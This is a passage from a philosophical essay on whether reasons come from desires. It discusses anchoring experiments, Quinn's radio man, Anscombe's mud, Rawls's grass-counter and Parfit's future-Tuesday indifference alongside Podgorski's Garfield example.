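Their explanation is that an anchor works when people can mistake it for information. In an earlier study, about a third of participants thought that their social security number was informative, but nobody could think this about a die they had just rolled. Across the experiments in the review, anchors had a sizeable effect when people might have taken them for a hint, and no effect when they clearly were not one. The evidence for the lack of effect is thin, since it comes only from this experiment and those of Fudenberg and colleagues.

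Newer work on anchoring in general is consistent with this. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results about many kinds of judgement and found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors had a larger effect when people's judgements were less precise. This was true both of the prices people would pay for hotels and donuts and of their estimates of how many dots they saw.

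For familiar goods, then, a number that people know to be random probably changes the prices they give by a few per cent at most, but a number that might be a hint can change them much more. The review by Ioannidis and colleagues includes seven later papers that used familiar goods and anchors of uncertain relevance, like the social security numbers. In these papers, people with high anchors gave prices between 6% and 53% higher than people with low ones. The difference in the original experiment was 71%.

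### Prices and basic desires

Even the original results would not show that a random number can create a basic desire. The most that someone will pay for a bottle of wine depends on how much they want it, what else they could do with the money, and what they believe about the wine. Combining these into a single figure is difficult, and the anchor seems to disturb that step. That would explain why students with high numbers wanted more money to hear the sound but didn't find it any worse compared with missing a bus. In the vinegar experiment, people were unsure how to trade one unpleasant thing for another, but nothing suggests that anyone began to enjoy either.

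The poetry reading is a harder case, because the question seems to have changed whether students wanted to go at all. But a student might know that she likes Whitman and dislikes being bored, and be unsure only whether the reading would be more enjoyable than boring. The question could then change her view of the reading without changing her basic desires.

Ariely and colleagues infer that economists should distinguish between the preferences people reveal in their choices and their "true" preferences. This suggests that each student had a correct price in mind, which the anchor hid, but the paper's own explanation suggests that the students had no such price. If a student's wishes limit the price only to somewhere between $5 and $30, she has no exact true price, so her answer of $25 doesn't misreport one. Her answer is more like picking one of two identical cans of soup. She goes wrong only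 if she later treats the $25 as evidence of how much she likes wine.

### When an accidental origin is a reason to revise

Explaining how someone came to have an attitude is different from discrediting it, though explaining a belief can sometimes discredit it too. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate what share of the United Nations' members were African. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates. Anyone who learns that the wheel influenced their estimate should distrust it, because the wheel had no connection with the right answer.

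An objectivist can argue similarly about desires. If some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, someone whose desire has an accidental cause would want one of those things only by luck, and so has a reason to reconsider. Reconsidering might well vindicate the desire. The woman who supports a football club because her first flat overlooked its ground may find that the club plays beautifully.

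A subjectivist can't apply this argument to basic desires. If the club is worth supporting only because she cares about it, there was no independent fact about its worth that she could have got wrong. On this view, objects have no independent merits, so no basic desire began as a response to them. An objection to accidental origins alone would therefore count against every basic desire, including the desire for water when thirsty.

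But subjectivists can still say that learning where a preference came from sometimes gives a person a reason to revise it. The easiest case is a preference that rests on a false belief, which Hume already allowed us to criticise. If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, many people offer more for the wine because they take the anchor as a hint about its value. Once they learn that the number has nothing to do with the wine's value, they lose that reason to offer more.

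A preference can also fail to serve the person's other desires. Suppose a student who wants to spend her money on whatever she will enjoy most offers $56 for the keyboard, then learns that students with low numbers offered about $16. Since the numbers have nothing to do with taste, the gap probably doesn't mean her group likes keyboards more. Her desire to spend well gives her a reason to consider what else she could buy for $56. She might still decide the keyboard is worth it, because the discovery casts doubt on how she arrived at the price without showing that the price is too high.

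Some people also care about how others influence them. Ariely and colleagues point out that a firm that posts a price for a new product may be setting an anchor for its customers. A customer who hates being manipulated has a reason to distrust what she is now willing to pay, but one who doesn't mind has no such reason unless the higher price conflicts with something else she wants.

None of this gives the football supporter a reason to change. She has no false beliefs about the club, her support doesn't get in the way of anything she cares about more, and she doesn't mind that she would support a different team if she had lived in a different flat. An idealising subjectivist might discount a desire that would not survive full information, but she already knows the whole story and still wants the club to win.

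This conclusion is harder to accept if someone gave her the preference deliberately. Suppose the club's marketing department had secretly hypnotised her, and she later found out and didn't mind. A subjectivist can say that the department wronged her and that other people have good reason to stop it doing so again. But the subjectivist must also say that she now has as much reason to go to the match as any other supporter who cares as much. An objectivist can ask whether football is worth so many of her Saturdays, but this questions the value of football rather than the origin of her preference. If the hypnotist had given her a love of Bach instead, its origin would be just as bad, yet most objectivists would see nothing wrong with her going to the concerts.

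## Desires without any point: the man who turns on radios

The football supporter came to her club by chance, but she sees something good in it. Philosophers have also imagined people who see nothing good in what they pursue. The best-known example is in Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993). Quinn supposes that he is in a strange state that consists only of a disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else.

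### Quinn's argument

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add details to rule out a mere reflex. The man will enter a room because he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes the radio is wired to explosives. So his beliefs and other desires guide what he does. But he doesn't turn on radios as a means to anything else, and the prospect of turning them on doesn't attract him.

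Quinn asks whether this state gives the man any reason to turn on a radio, even a weak one, and even when it would cost him nothing. Quinn thinks not. The state may explain what the man does, but "it does not make the act sensible". This suggests an argument against subjectivism:

- A bare disposition to do something gives no reason to do it.
- Subjectivists say that reasons come from desires, and desires are dispositions of this kind.
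- So subjectivists try to get reasons from states that cannot provide any.

A post on the blog The Space of Reasons (2014) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Ulrike Heuer. According to Heuer, Humeans believe that people can desire anything, and that an action is at least slightly justified if it would satisfy a desire. If someone can desire to turn on radios, then the radio man's behaviour has some justification, which seems wrong. But the argument assumes that the radio man has a desire, and Quinn said he was not at all sure of that.

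Quinn doesn't argue for his verdict that the man has no reason to turn on radios, so Smithies and Weiss try to. They imagine the man reflecting on what he is doing. He doesn't enjoy it, it does nobody any good, and the fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. He could only reasonably conclude that he has no reason to do it. They add the general principle that people have a reason only if reflection alone would make it rational for them to believe they have one.

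They support this principle with an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which a person forms accurate beliefs about objects in a blind part of their visual field without any experience of seeing them. Unless the person has evidence that these beliefs tend to be right, there seems to be no reason for them to hold the beliefs, however reliable the beliefs are.

This argument concerns what is rational given the person's own information. Subjectivists such as Hubin are usually more interested in what would be advisable given the facts, which people often can't work out by reflection. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone who wants gin is about to drink a cocktail that, unknown to them, contains petrol. They have a strong reason not to drink it, but they couldn't discover that by reflection. So the principle doesn't settle whether the radio man has a reason in Hubin's sense. Quinn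 has to rely, against Hubin, on the intuition that nothing counts in favour of turning on the radios.

Quinn thinks the man lacks the thought that his action leads to something good or away from something bad. But suppose turning on radios were good for him only because he was disposed to do it. Then the thought that it was good would just be another thought about his disposition. For Quinn's remedy to work, whether something is good must depend on more than whether the man is disposed to pursue it.

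### A saucer of mud and blades of grass

Philosophers often discuss the radio man alongside two older examples, which their authors used for other purposes. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he replies that he just wants it, not for anything. Anscombe expects the listener to keep asking what he finds desirable about it. He might see the mud as a symbol of something, or find it delightful.

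*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe as saying that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the thing has this feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains that for Anscombe, if we keep asking why someone wants something, we must eventually reach an answer that describes it as desirable. A gardener might want mud to pot a seedling, and want the seedling for its beautiful flowers. It would then be odd to ask what the gardener wants with beauty.

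Anscombe doubts that we can make sense of the man's claim to want mud, rather than granting that he wants it and denying that he has a reason to get it. A subjectivist could agree with her and say that if he has no desire for mud, he has no reason to get any.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good in terms of what it is rational for them to want, given a rational plan for their life, and uses the example to see what this definition implies. Rawls first considers other explanations, such as the man being neurotic and counting grass to avoid people. But if the man really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can change this, Rawls accepts that a life built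 around counting grass is good for him.

Later philosophers used such cases to object to the theory that a person's life goes well when their desires are satisfied. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner, 2016) describes David Brink's example of a devoted lint collector and Richard Kraut's example of a man who tries to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. The critics find it obvious that success in such projects would not make anyone's life better.

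But Rawls's man enjoys counting grass, and Quinn's man gets nothing out of turning on radios. Rawls is also discussing what is good for a person, while Quinn is discussing what a person has reason to do. People can have reasons to do things that aren't good for them, such as giving up a holiday to help a stranger. Someone could therefore agree with both Rawls and Quinn.

### Must a desire be intelligible?

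In *Reasons for Actions* (1971), which Hubin discusses in *Irrational Desires*, Richard Norman turned Anscombe's point about wanting into a claim about reasons. Norman thinks that merely wanting a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless we can see it as wanting something else, such as to enjoy a smell. A desire can end a justification only if the description of what the person wants makes further reasons unnecessary. Norman infers that the reason is then that the thing fits this description, not that the person wants it, and a subjectivist has to resist this inference.

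Hubin replies by asking what is unintelligible about the desire of the woman who wants the mud, whom he calls Scarlet. It may be unclear what she wants. If she thinks that owning mud is an honour, she may want to own some. If she thinks that holding mud protects her from poltergeists, she may want to hold some and not care who owns it. Asking what she wants it for is a good way to find out. But suppose we already know that Scarlet wants to keep this particular saucer of mud with her always, and for no further reason. We might still wonder how she came to want this, but we can understand a belief without knowing what caused it, and Hubin thinks the same is true of a desire.

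We might also find it hard to sympathise with Scarlet. If she told us that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of home, we would understand its place in her life. Hubin agrees that without such a story we don't fully understand her. But he thinks she can have a reason to hold the mud whether or not anyone else understands why she wants to. This seems right, because otherwise she could gain a reason just because someone else came to understand her.

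Norman may mean only that no further reason supports the desire. But Hubin thinks this is true of every basic desire, even the desire to avoid pain. Human biology explains the desire to avoid pain and not Scarlet's desire, but Hubin thinks it justifies neither. Norman could reply that pain, unlike a lack of mud, is bad in itself, but he would then be relying on an objective standard, and the demand for intelligibility would add little to it.

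Bruckner tries to keep something like Anscombe's requirement without becoming an objectivist. He thinks that satisfying a desire makes someone's life better only if they could describe what they want in a way that lets others understand what they see in it. A woman who wants to watch the sunset might say that the colours are gorgeous. But if she could say only that she was brought up to watch it and now does so out of habit, Bruckner would conclude that watching it does her no good. A grass-counter who can explain what he enjoys about counting would pass this test. The radio man would fail it because he could not say what he sees in turning on radios.

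Bruckner regards this as a subjective theory because what is good for a person still depends on that person's attitudes. But the test also depends on what other people can understand. If they must recognise what the woman sees in the sunset as worth pursuing, their ideas of what is worth pursuing limit what can be good for her. She didn't choose this standard, even though it isn't quite objective, and it might exclude someone whose tastes are very unusual.

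### What the radio man lacks

Subjectivists can also reply that Quinn's picture of desire leaves something out. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes Quinn's example to show that desiring something usually involves seeing something good about it. On Scanlon's account, people desire something if their attention keeps turning to what seem to them to be reasons for it. His example is a man who finds himself eagerly reading computer advertisements and thinking of the new models' features as reasons to buy one.

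In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) doubt that this is what the radio man lacks. Suppose he also keeps thinking how pleasant it would be if every radio nearby were on. These thoughts might be just another symptom of his obsession, perhaps caused by a brain tumour, and he might truthfully say that he has no wish to turn on any radios. Besides, a very young child can want a cuddle without any concept of a reason or of something being good.

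Copp and Sobel suggest that he lacks a wide enough range of dispositions to count as wanting to turn on radios. People are disposed to blink, but they don't normally desire to. Someone who wants coffee ice cream thinks about it, plans how to get some and notices which shops sell it. If the radio man planned his walks to pass as many radios as possible, and complained when people hid theirs, it would be more natural to say he wanted to turn them on. He might still deny it, as an ex-smoker with a craving might say "I have no desire to smoke". Copp and Sobel think such a denial is a way of refusing to endorse a desire, not evidence that the person doesn't have one.

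This account requires no objective standard, because it describes only the man's psychology. But Quinn can easily reply that if being disposed to turn on radios gives the man no reason to do so, it is hard to see why planning to turn them on would give him one. A subjectivist who relies on a list of such dispositions has to explain why having more of them creates a reason.

Scanlon's account doesn't help subjectivists either, because it uses the idea of a reason to explain what a desire is. A feature of a computer may seem to be a reason to buy it without being one, and Scanlon doesn't think the buyer's desires settle whether it is. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, points out that Scanlon thinks even desires in Scanlon's sense rarely provide reasons. In his view, reasons depend on whether the thing really has the features that make it worth having. A subjectivist who adopted all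 of this account would therefore be accepting an objective standard.

Smithies and Weiss think the radio man lacks feeling. If the prospect of turning on radios attracted him for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it. They distinguish attraction from compulsion. Someone about to be sick may feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding anything attractive about it. They also distinguish attraction from enjoyment, because people look forward to retirements that turn out to be boring. A person doesn't have to feel the attraction all the time to have a reason. Someone who hates tomatoes has a reason to avoid them at a salad bar even while absorbed in conversation.

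This account allows many strange desires to provide reasons. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man has an urge to drink a can of paint. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any more sensible. Smithies and Weiss reply that the man does have some reason to drink the paint, but a much stronger reason not to if he knows it will make him ill.

Smithies and Weiss's explanation of why feelings matter might still bring in an objective standard. They say that feeling positively about an action gives a person a reason to believe it has some value, and that this is enough to give the person a reason to act. If that value exists whatever anyone feels, the explanation isn't subjectivist. But if the value is only the person's attraction to the action, the belief adds nothing to the attraction. Smithies and Weiss can accept that the value doesn't depend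 on feelings, since they don't claim that all reasons come from desires. A subjectivist should instead say that attraction provides a reason by itself. Quinn could ask why attraction can do this when a disposition can't, but a person who feels attracted can at least say something for the action from their own point of view.

### Urges and values

A subjectivist might also answer Quinn that things matter to people because they value them, and that the radio man doesn't value turning on radios. Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, considers a view of this kind because of what he calls alien desires, which people feel but don't regard as truly their own. An unwilling addict, for instance, craves a drug but rejects the craving. Hubin doesn't fully define values, but he thinks they tend to last, survive reflection and explain many of a person's other desires. If only values provided reasons,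 neither the addict's craving nor the radio man's urge would provide any.

But Hubin rejects this view because it would also exclude harmless whims. Suppose he is walking home in the rain from a formal occasion and feels like taking off his shoes and stomping through the puddles. It wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants, so he seems to have a reason to do it. Yet he doesn't value stomping through puddles, and it would be strange to insist that he does it for the sake of something he does value, such as *joie de vivre*. Hubin's brother-in-law plans to play golf in every county in Illinois, and this plan may not rest on any deeper value either.

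Hubin therefore suggests that any desire provides a reason unless it conflicts with the person's values. This rules out the addict's craving as a reason, but not every version of the radio man's urge. The urge gives him no reason if he values self-control and hates what he is doing, but it does give him one if he doesn't mind and the urge counts as a desire. Hubin adds that some supposed whims aren't desires, because people are only toying with the thought of wanting something. But this doesn't fit the radio man, who actually turns radios on.

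We can distinguish urges from values without an objective standard, as long as the difference lies in the person's psychology. But this means that people can value anything. If a woman has turned on radios for years, approves of doing so after careful thought, and has organised her life around it, then by Hubin's description she values turning on radios, however pointless it seems to everyone else. A subjectivist who says that nobody could really value such a thing is judging what is worth valuing rather than describing what valuing is.

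Hubin also has to explain why values can prevent other desires from providing reasons. He suggests that people could not govern their own lives otherwise, but he admits that this only points towards an answer. If this explanation applies even to people who don't care about governing their own lives, Hubin is relying on a standard that applies to everyone, as he did with the gambler. But this standard doesn't favour any particular values, so it can't be used to condemn the woman who values turning on radios.

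Idealisation may not exclude every pointless desire. The philosopher Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational only if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Bruckner notes that the desire of Rawls's grass-counter seems likely to fail this test once the man has thought about everything else he could be doing. But he might think about all the alternatives and go on counting.

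The test can also remove desires that seem good. Hubin imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe but would lose her appetite if she vividly pictured where it comes from. She is squeamish but has no principled objection to eating it, so it is hard to see why the fact that she would lose her appetite should mean she has no reason to eat it now. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin says that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive such reflection, not whether it would. But anyone who says the desire to count grass should not survive, even though it would, needs a standard that doesn't come from the grass-counter.

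### A weak reason to turn on a radio

Subjectivists can also accept that the radio man has a reason but say that it is too weak for us to notice. Hubin uses this reply for whims such as the thought of stepping off a cliff, which can occur to people who have every reason to live. If such a whim is a desire, it may provide a reason that much stronger reasons overwhelm. Hubin compares this to riding in a speeding boat, where passengers can't tell from the ride whether a feeble propeller is pushing against the powerful one. People may deny that there is any reason to jump because mentioning such a weak one would be pointless and misleading.

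This is a good reply about cliffs, but Quinn specifically includes radios that the man could turn on without giving anything up, so nothing outweighs his reason to do it. If a radio is within reach and he has no other relevant desire, the subjectivist must say that he has most reason to turn it on and would be making a mistake if he left it off. That is much harder to accept than the claim that he has a tiny reason. Hubin would point out that we accept the same conclusion about the puddles. But he feels like stomping through the puddles, and the example would be less convincing if his legs simply carried him into them.

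Some objectivists also accept that worthless activities can be worth doing for people who want to do them. Reitsma (2017), in *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, But*, describes a disagreement between Rachel Cohon and Susan Wolf about a basic desire to stick one's finger in goo. Cohon thinks the desire provides no reason, because doing so has no objective value. Wolf thinks such a desire might provide a reason as long as its object isn't bad, though a desire for revenge would not. Reitsma says that if he had the desire, he might welcome it as a small protest against prim standards of cleanliness. But the protest would give the desire a point, which the radio man's urge doesn't have.

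The claim that the man has a weak reason doesn't require an objective standard, and it treats all dispositions to act the same way. But the only support for it is the theory that Quinn's example was meant to test. Hubin thinks that we should sometimes let a theory settle cases where our intuitions are unreliable. That is reasonable when stronger reasons might keep us from noticing a weak one, but nothing would keep us from noticing the radio man's.

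Subjectivists therefore do better to say that reasons come from desires that involve some felt attraction, and that the radio man's urge isn't one of these. They must then accept that anyone who *is* attracted to turning on radios has a reason to do so, even though it achieves no more for that person than for Quinn's man. An objectivist may agree that this person has a reason, but say that this is because they enjoy it and enjoyment is valuable. Suppose instead that the person feels drawn to every silent radio but is disappointed each time by how little they enjoy turning it on. The subjectivist will say that they still have a reason to turn on the next one, whereas an objectivist like Cohon will say that they never had a reason.

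## Indifference to pain on certain days of the week

The radio man pursues something that seems pointless. A person could also have an aim with an obvious point, such as avoiding pain, but care about it in a pattern that nothing seems to support. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, except that he never cares about future Tuesdays. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than in slight pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, though, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

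The man knows how much each operation would hurt, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar, so his preference doesn't rest on a factual mistake. He could defend his choice only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason to prefer it. Parfit concludes: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

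### A preference that reverses every Tuesday

Suppose the man has an operation scheduled for Wednesday that will cause him a pain of 1 on some scale. The hospital could operate on Tuesday instead, but that would cause a pain of 10. On Monday he pays £20 to move the operation to Tuesday, because he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. Early on Tuesday morning he begins to care about it, and he pays another £20 to move the operation back. He now has his original appointment and is £40 poorer.

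Like Maurice, he could avoid this loss by thinking ahead. If he expects to change his mind on Tuesday, he has no reason to pay on Monday for a change that he will undo. But he might then pay for a Tuesday appointment that he can't cancel, and on Tuesday he would be willing to pay even more to get out of it. Neither date for the operation will suit him on both Monday and Tuesday.

This is a structural fault, but it differs from Maurice's. Maurice's preferences conflict at a single time, whereas this man's fit together well enough on Monday and again on Tuesday but conflict from one day to the next. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender counts preferences as consistent over time only if the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same as the days go by. People can change their minds without being irrational when they learn something or their tastes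 develop, but Parfit's man learns nothing at midnight and can predict that he will change back a day later.

So if his preferences seem irrational to us, it is hard to tell whether we are reacting to how he singles out Tuesdays or to the weekly reversal in what he prefers.

The man who helps flood victims only within a mile of his home is a clearer case, at least while he stays where he is. If he moved three miles away, he would stop caring about his old neighbours and start caring about people he used to ignore. Parfit adds that someone who cared about nobody else might be deplorable without being irrational. The within-a-mile altruist may therefore do far more good than a completely selfish man and still be more open to being called irrational, because Parfit objects to where his concern stops rather than to how little he cares.

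### Garfield and his Mondays

Podgorski removes the reversal with the example of Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than pain on any other day. Pain feels the same to him on Mondays, but he strongly wants not to have it then. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. If he finds out that a painful childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday and not a Monday, he is relieved. Podgorski calls this bias "uncentered" because Garfield cares more about Monday's pain whether that Monday is past, present or future.

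Suppose that pain on a Monday counts triple for Garfield. A pain of 4 on Monday then counts as 12, and a pain of 10 on Tuesday counts as 10. He therefore chooses the pain on Tuesday, although it will hurt two and a half times as much.

This ranking is consistent. It gives every pain a single number, so he can't rank one pain as worse than a second, the second as worse than a third, and the third as worse than the first. The ranking also extends to gambles. A 50% chance of a pain of 4 on Monday counts as 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is just as bad for him as a certain pain of 6 on Tuesday. If he ranks all gambles this way, he meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

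His ranking is also stable over time. If he pays £20 on Sunday to move an operation from Monday to Tuesday, he is still glad of it on Monday, and on Tuesday while it hurts. He would refuse a free pill that made him care about Mondays as other people do, because he would then accept the pain of 4 on Monday, which he now regards as the worse outcome.

Garfield does break one condition, which Callender calls Invariance. It requires that a person's preferences not depend on the calendar. On Sunday, Garfield would rather have a pain of 10 in two days' time than a pain of 4 tomorrow. Asked the same question on Monday, he prefers the pain of 4, because neither pain would now fall on a Monday. But he hasn't changed his mind about any particular pain on any particular day. The argument Callender finds for Invariance rests on the claim, common among philosophers, that a mere date is no reason to care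 more or less about something. So a critic who cites Invariance against Garfield repeats the charge of arbitrariness without supporting it.

Garfield also isn't irrational merely because he responds to something other than the pain itself. Parfit complains that people like him care less about a pain because of a "purely positional" property, not because of what the pain is like. As Podgorski points out, whose pain it is isn't part of what the pain is like either, yet few people think a mother is irrational to care more about her own child's pain than about a stranger's. Parfit's remaining complaint is that the line between Mondays and other days is arbitrary.

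### Would the Tuesday pain be as bad?

Sharon Street, who thinks an agent's reasons depend on whatever values the agent starts with, defends Parfit's man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes Street's two readings of the example.

On one reading, the man stops being indifferent at midnight, as in the story about the hospital. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as though a different person took over his body once a week. If this reading is right, we may be reacting to how his Monday self treats his Tuesday self, which looks more like cruelty than irrationality.

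On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls him Indy and supposes that an odd evolutionary history made him this way. When something hurts him on a Tuesday, he notices the pain but stays calm, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Street argues that once we imagine Indy in detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational, because it isn't clear that he suffers in the ordinary way on Tuesdays.

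Chappell agrees that Indy is sensible but thinks he is no longer an example of what Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and lost track of the days, he might work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. His calm coincides with Tuesday but isn't a response to it. Indy therefore has the ordinary preference to have pain when it won't bother him, like a patient who books dental work for the hour when the anaesthetic will be working.

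Chappell proposes a third reading, on which the man's psychology is the same every day and he cares about Tuesdays as such. If he wrongly believes that today is Wednesday, a pain will feel as terrible to him as it would on any other day. To separate this man from Indy, Chappell imagines a machine that can give people any experience, and offers each of them a choice:

- On Tuesday, the machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't distance himself from the pain.
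- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

A man who is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays will choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Chappell argues that Street has a problem whichever option Indy, the man in her example, chooses. If he chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and had just never had to face any. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

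The machine shows that Indy's calm is no defence for someone who would suffer as much on Tuesday as on any other day. It is no defence for Garfield either, since Podgorski stipulates that pain feels the same to him on Mondays. But the dilemma doesn't explain what is wrong with choosing the intense suffering. Chappell relies on the intuition that the choice is irrational. Street could say that a man who makes this choice is one of the "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her subtitle, very strange but not mistaken about anything, and a critic would need an argument to show otherwise.

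### The argument from arbitrariness

Meghan Sullivan's principle of non-arbitrariness, published in 2018, is the basis of the best-known argument. Podgorski applies it to people like Garfield as follows:

1. At any given time, a rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences.
2. The date of an experience is an arbitrary difference.
3. Garfield's preferences are sensitive to the date.
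4. So Garfield's preferences are irrational.

A difference is arbitrary here if it doesn't provide a reason to prefer one thing to another. The third premise is true by description, so the argument depends on the first two. The words "at any given time" mean that the argument doesn't rely on Garfield changing his mind.

One objection to the first premise is that it rules out too much, including a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, since neither flavour gives everyone a reason to choose it. Podgorski replies that someone who prefers chocolate usually likes the taste more, and that this is a good reason for the preference. Garfield has no similar reason, because Monday's pain doesn't feel any more unpleasant to him than pain on other days.

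People can also be reasonably mistaken about their reasons, which complicates the question. It can be rational to drink poison if one has good grounds for thinking it is water, and perhaps it could also be rational to care about Mondays if one had good grounds for thinking that they matter. Some philosophers reply that beliefs about reasons work differently from beliefs about what is in a glass, or that it is never reasonable to be wrong about reasons. A simpler reply is to suppose that Garfield is fully informed and ask whether his preference would still be rational.

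### Does a basic preference need a reason?

Humeans reject the first premise because they think that basic preferences never rest on reasons. If they are right, every difference is arbitrary in Sullivan's sense, even the difference between agony and a pleasant afternoon, so her principle would require rational people to be indifferent to everything. Humeans do criticise preferences that conflict or depend on a false belief, but Garfield's preferences do neither.

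Hubin gives a reply of this kind on behalf of Parfit's man. Parfit asks him to justify his indifference to Tuesdays, and he can't. But if he could, for example by saying that future Tuesdays are special, his indifference would rest on a belief about Tuesdays and a desire to ignore special days, so it would not be basic. So Parfit is asking for a justification that no basic preference could have. Hubin adds that before we demand a reason from this man, we should make sure we could give him one for our own pattern of concern, which includes Tuesdays.

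A critic might say that Hubin has misunderstood the challenge. The man already cares about pain on six days of the week, and the critic wants to know why he leaves out the seventh, not why he cares about pain at all. It seems that one could ask for a reason for the exception even if there is no reason for the general concern.

But this assumes that the man has a general desire to avoid pain and makes an exception to it. He may simply have a basic desire to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday. Besides, most people have a similar gap in their concern. Someone who works hard to avoid his own pain but does little about the pain of strangers could also be asked why he leaves them out. Parfit would welcome this comparison, because he argues in the same book that the boundaries between people matter less than we think. Podgorski points out, however, that this conclusion is controversial and so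 not much use as a premise in an argument against Garfield.

The comparison doesn't show that Tuesdays and strangers are alike, because a man can distinguish his own pain from a stranger's by pointing out that he will be the one to feel it. Hubin and Parfit disagree about whether this is a better reason than "it will be on a Tuesday". Hubin replies, as he does to any charge of arbitrariness, that Parfit has not shown that rationality requires everyone to adopt a point of view from which the day of the week is irrelevant.

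A less radical way to reject the first premise is to accept that there are reasons for preferences but deny that every rational preference needs one. Lowry and Peterson, in *Pure Time Preference*, defend preferences based on what they call neutral grounds, which count neither for nor against a preference. Someone may prefer to see an opera tonight rather than next month, even if the performance would be just as good. The date gives her no reason to prefer tonight, but nothing counts against her preference either, so it is rationally permissible. Podgorski compares this with morality, in which an act is permissible by default if there are no moral reasons for or against it.

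This defence of Garfield is plausible when the pains are equal. If he will have a pain of 4 whichever day he chooses, nothing seems to count against choosing Tuesday. The defence is much less plausible when he accepts a pain of 10 on Tuesday to avoid a pain of 4 on another day. If there are reasons for preferences at all, the extra pain is presumably a reason against choosing Tuesday, and a neutral ground can't outweigh it because neutral grounds have no weight. To defend that choice, Garfield needs either the Humean view that there are no reasons for preferences or a reason in favour of Tuesday.

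### Can Garfield's preference supply its own reason?

The second premise states that dates don't provide reasons. To challenge it, Garfield only has to claim that he has a reason to prefer pain on Tuesdays, not that everybody does, which would be absurd. Some familiar views about well-being imply that he has such a reason. Suppose that it is good for a person to have their desires satisfied, and that people have reasons to care about their own good. Since Garfield wants to avoid pain on Mondays, it is then better for him, in at least one way, if the pain comes on a Tuesday, and this gives him a reason to prefer it.

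Philosophers who hold this theory of well-being often restrict which desires count. Some count only desires about the person's own life, or desires the person knows will be satisfied, or desires the person still has when they are satisfied. Others count only desires that the person wants to have, or would have with full information. Podgorski points out that Garfield's desire could pass all of these tests. It is about his own life, and we can suppose that he knows when he satisfies it, still has it then, wants to have it, and knows all the facts.

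A preference that creates its own reason is odd. Garfield can't originally have formed his preference for that reason, since the reason did not exist until he had the preference. Podgorski suggests that he could come to hold it rationally in two steps. He first prefers pain on Tuesdays for no reason, which is irrational. He then realises that Tuesdays are now better for him and starts to prefer them for that reason. The preference would be rational from then on.

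If this works, the principle of non-arbitrariness is easy to satisfy. Anyone who prefers something for no reason can become rational by noticing the preference. Podgorski is less sympathetic to a similar idea about caring for other people. If a man gives more weight to the interests of green-eyed people, he isn't justified merely because he does so. The same seems true of the within-a-mile altruist. A subjectivist can answer that this objection is moral. People just beyond the mile may have a complaint against the altruist, but only Garfield has to feel his own pain.

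Critics sometimes object instead that Garfield is imprudent. He ends up with a pain of 10 when he could have had a pain of 4, and it seems irrational to prefer what is worse for oneself. If satisfying his desires is part of what is good for him, it isn't clear that he does prefer what is worse. But Podgorski thinks the objection fails even if we measure Garfield's good by pain alone. Rationality doesn't require people to pursue only their own good. It may require them to give their own good some weight, but Garfield does, since he cares about how much he suffers as well as about Mondays.

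The critic could say that Garfield is irrational by the standard of prudence, which considers only a person's own good. Podgorski replies that we could just as easily invent "Monday-prudential rationality", which gives special weight to Mondays, and Garfield would be perfectly rational by that standard. The critic has to show that prudence has authority that the invented standard lacks, and that no other legitimate concern can compete with it. Since people can rationally care about things like making beautiful art, the critic needs a way to exclude Mondays without excluding art. The obvious way is to call a concern with Mondays arbitrary, but then the appeal to prudence adds nothing.

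### Does anyone have preferences like these?

Most preferences about dates depend on something other than the date itself. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender 2022) gives the example of a person who wants flowers on their tenth wedding anniversary and cares much less about getting them afterwards. Philosophers call this preference impure, because the date matters only for what happened on it. A pure time preference concerns only when something happens. Garfield's is pure, as is a strange fixation on receiving gifts on a certain date. Callender notes that followers of Hume would allow the fixation too, as long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences.

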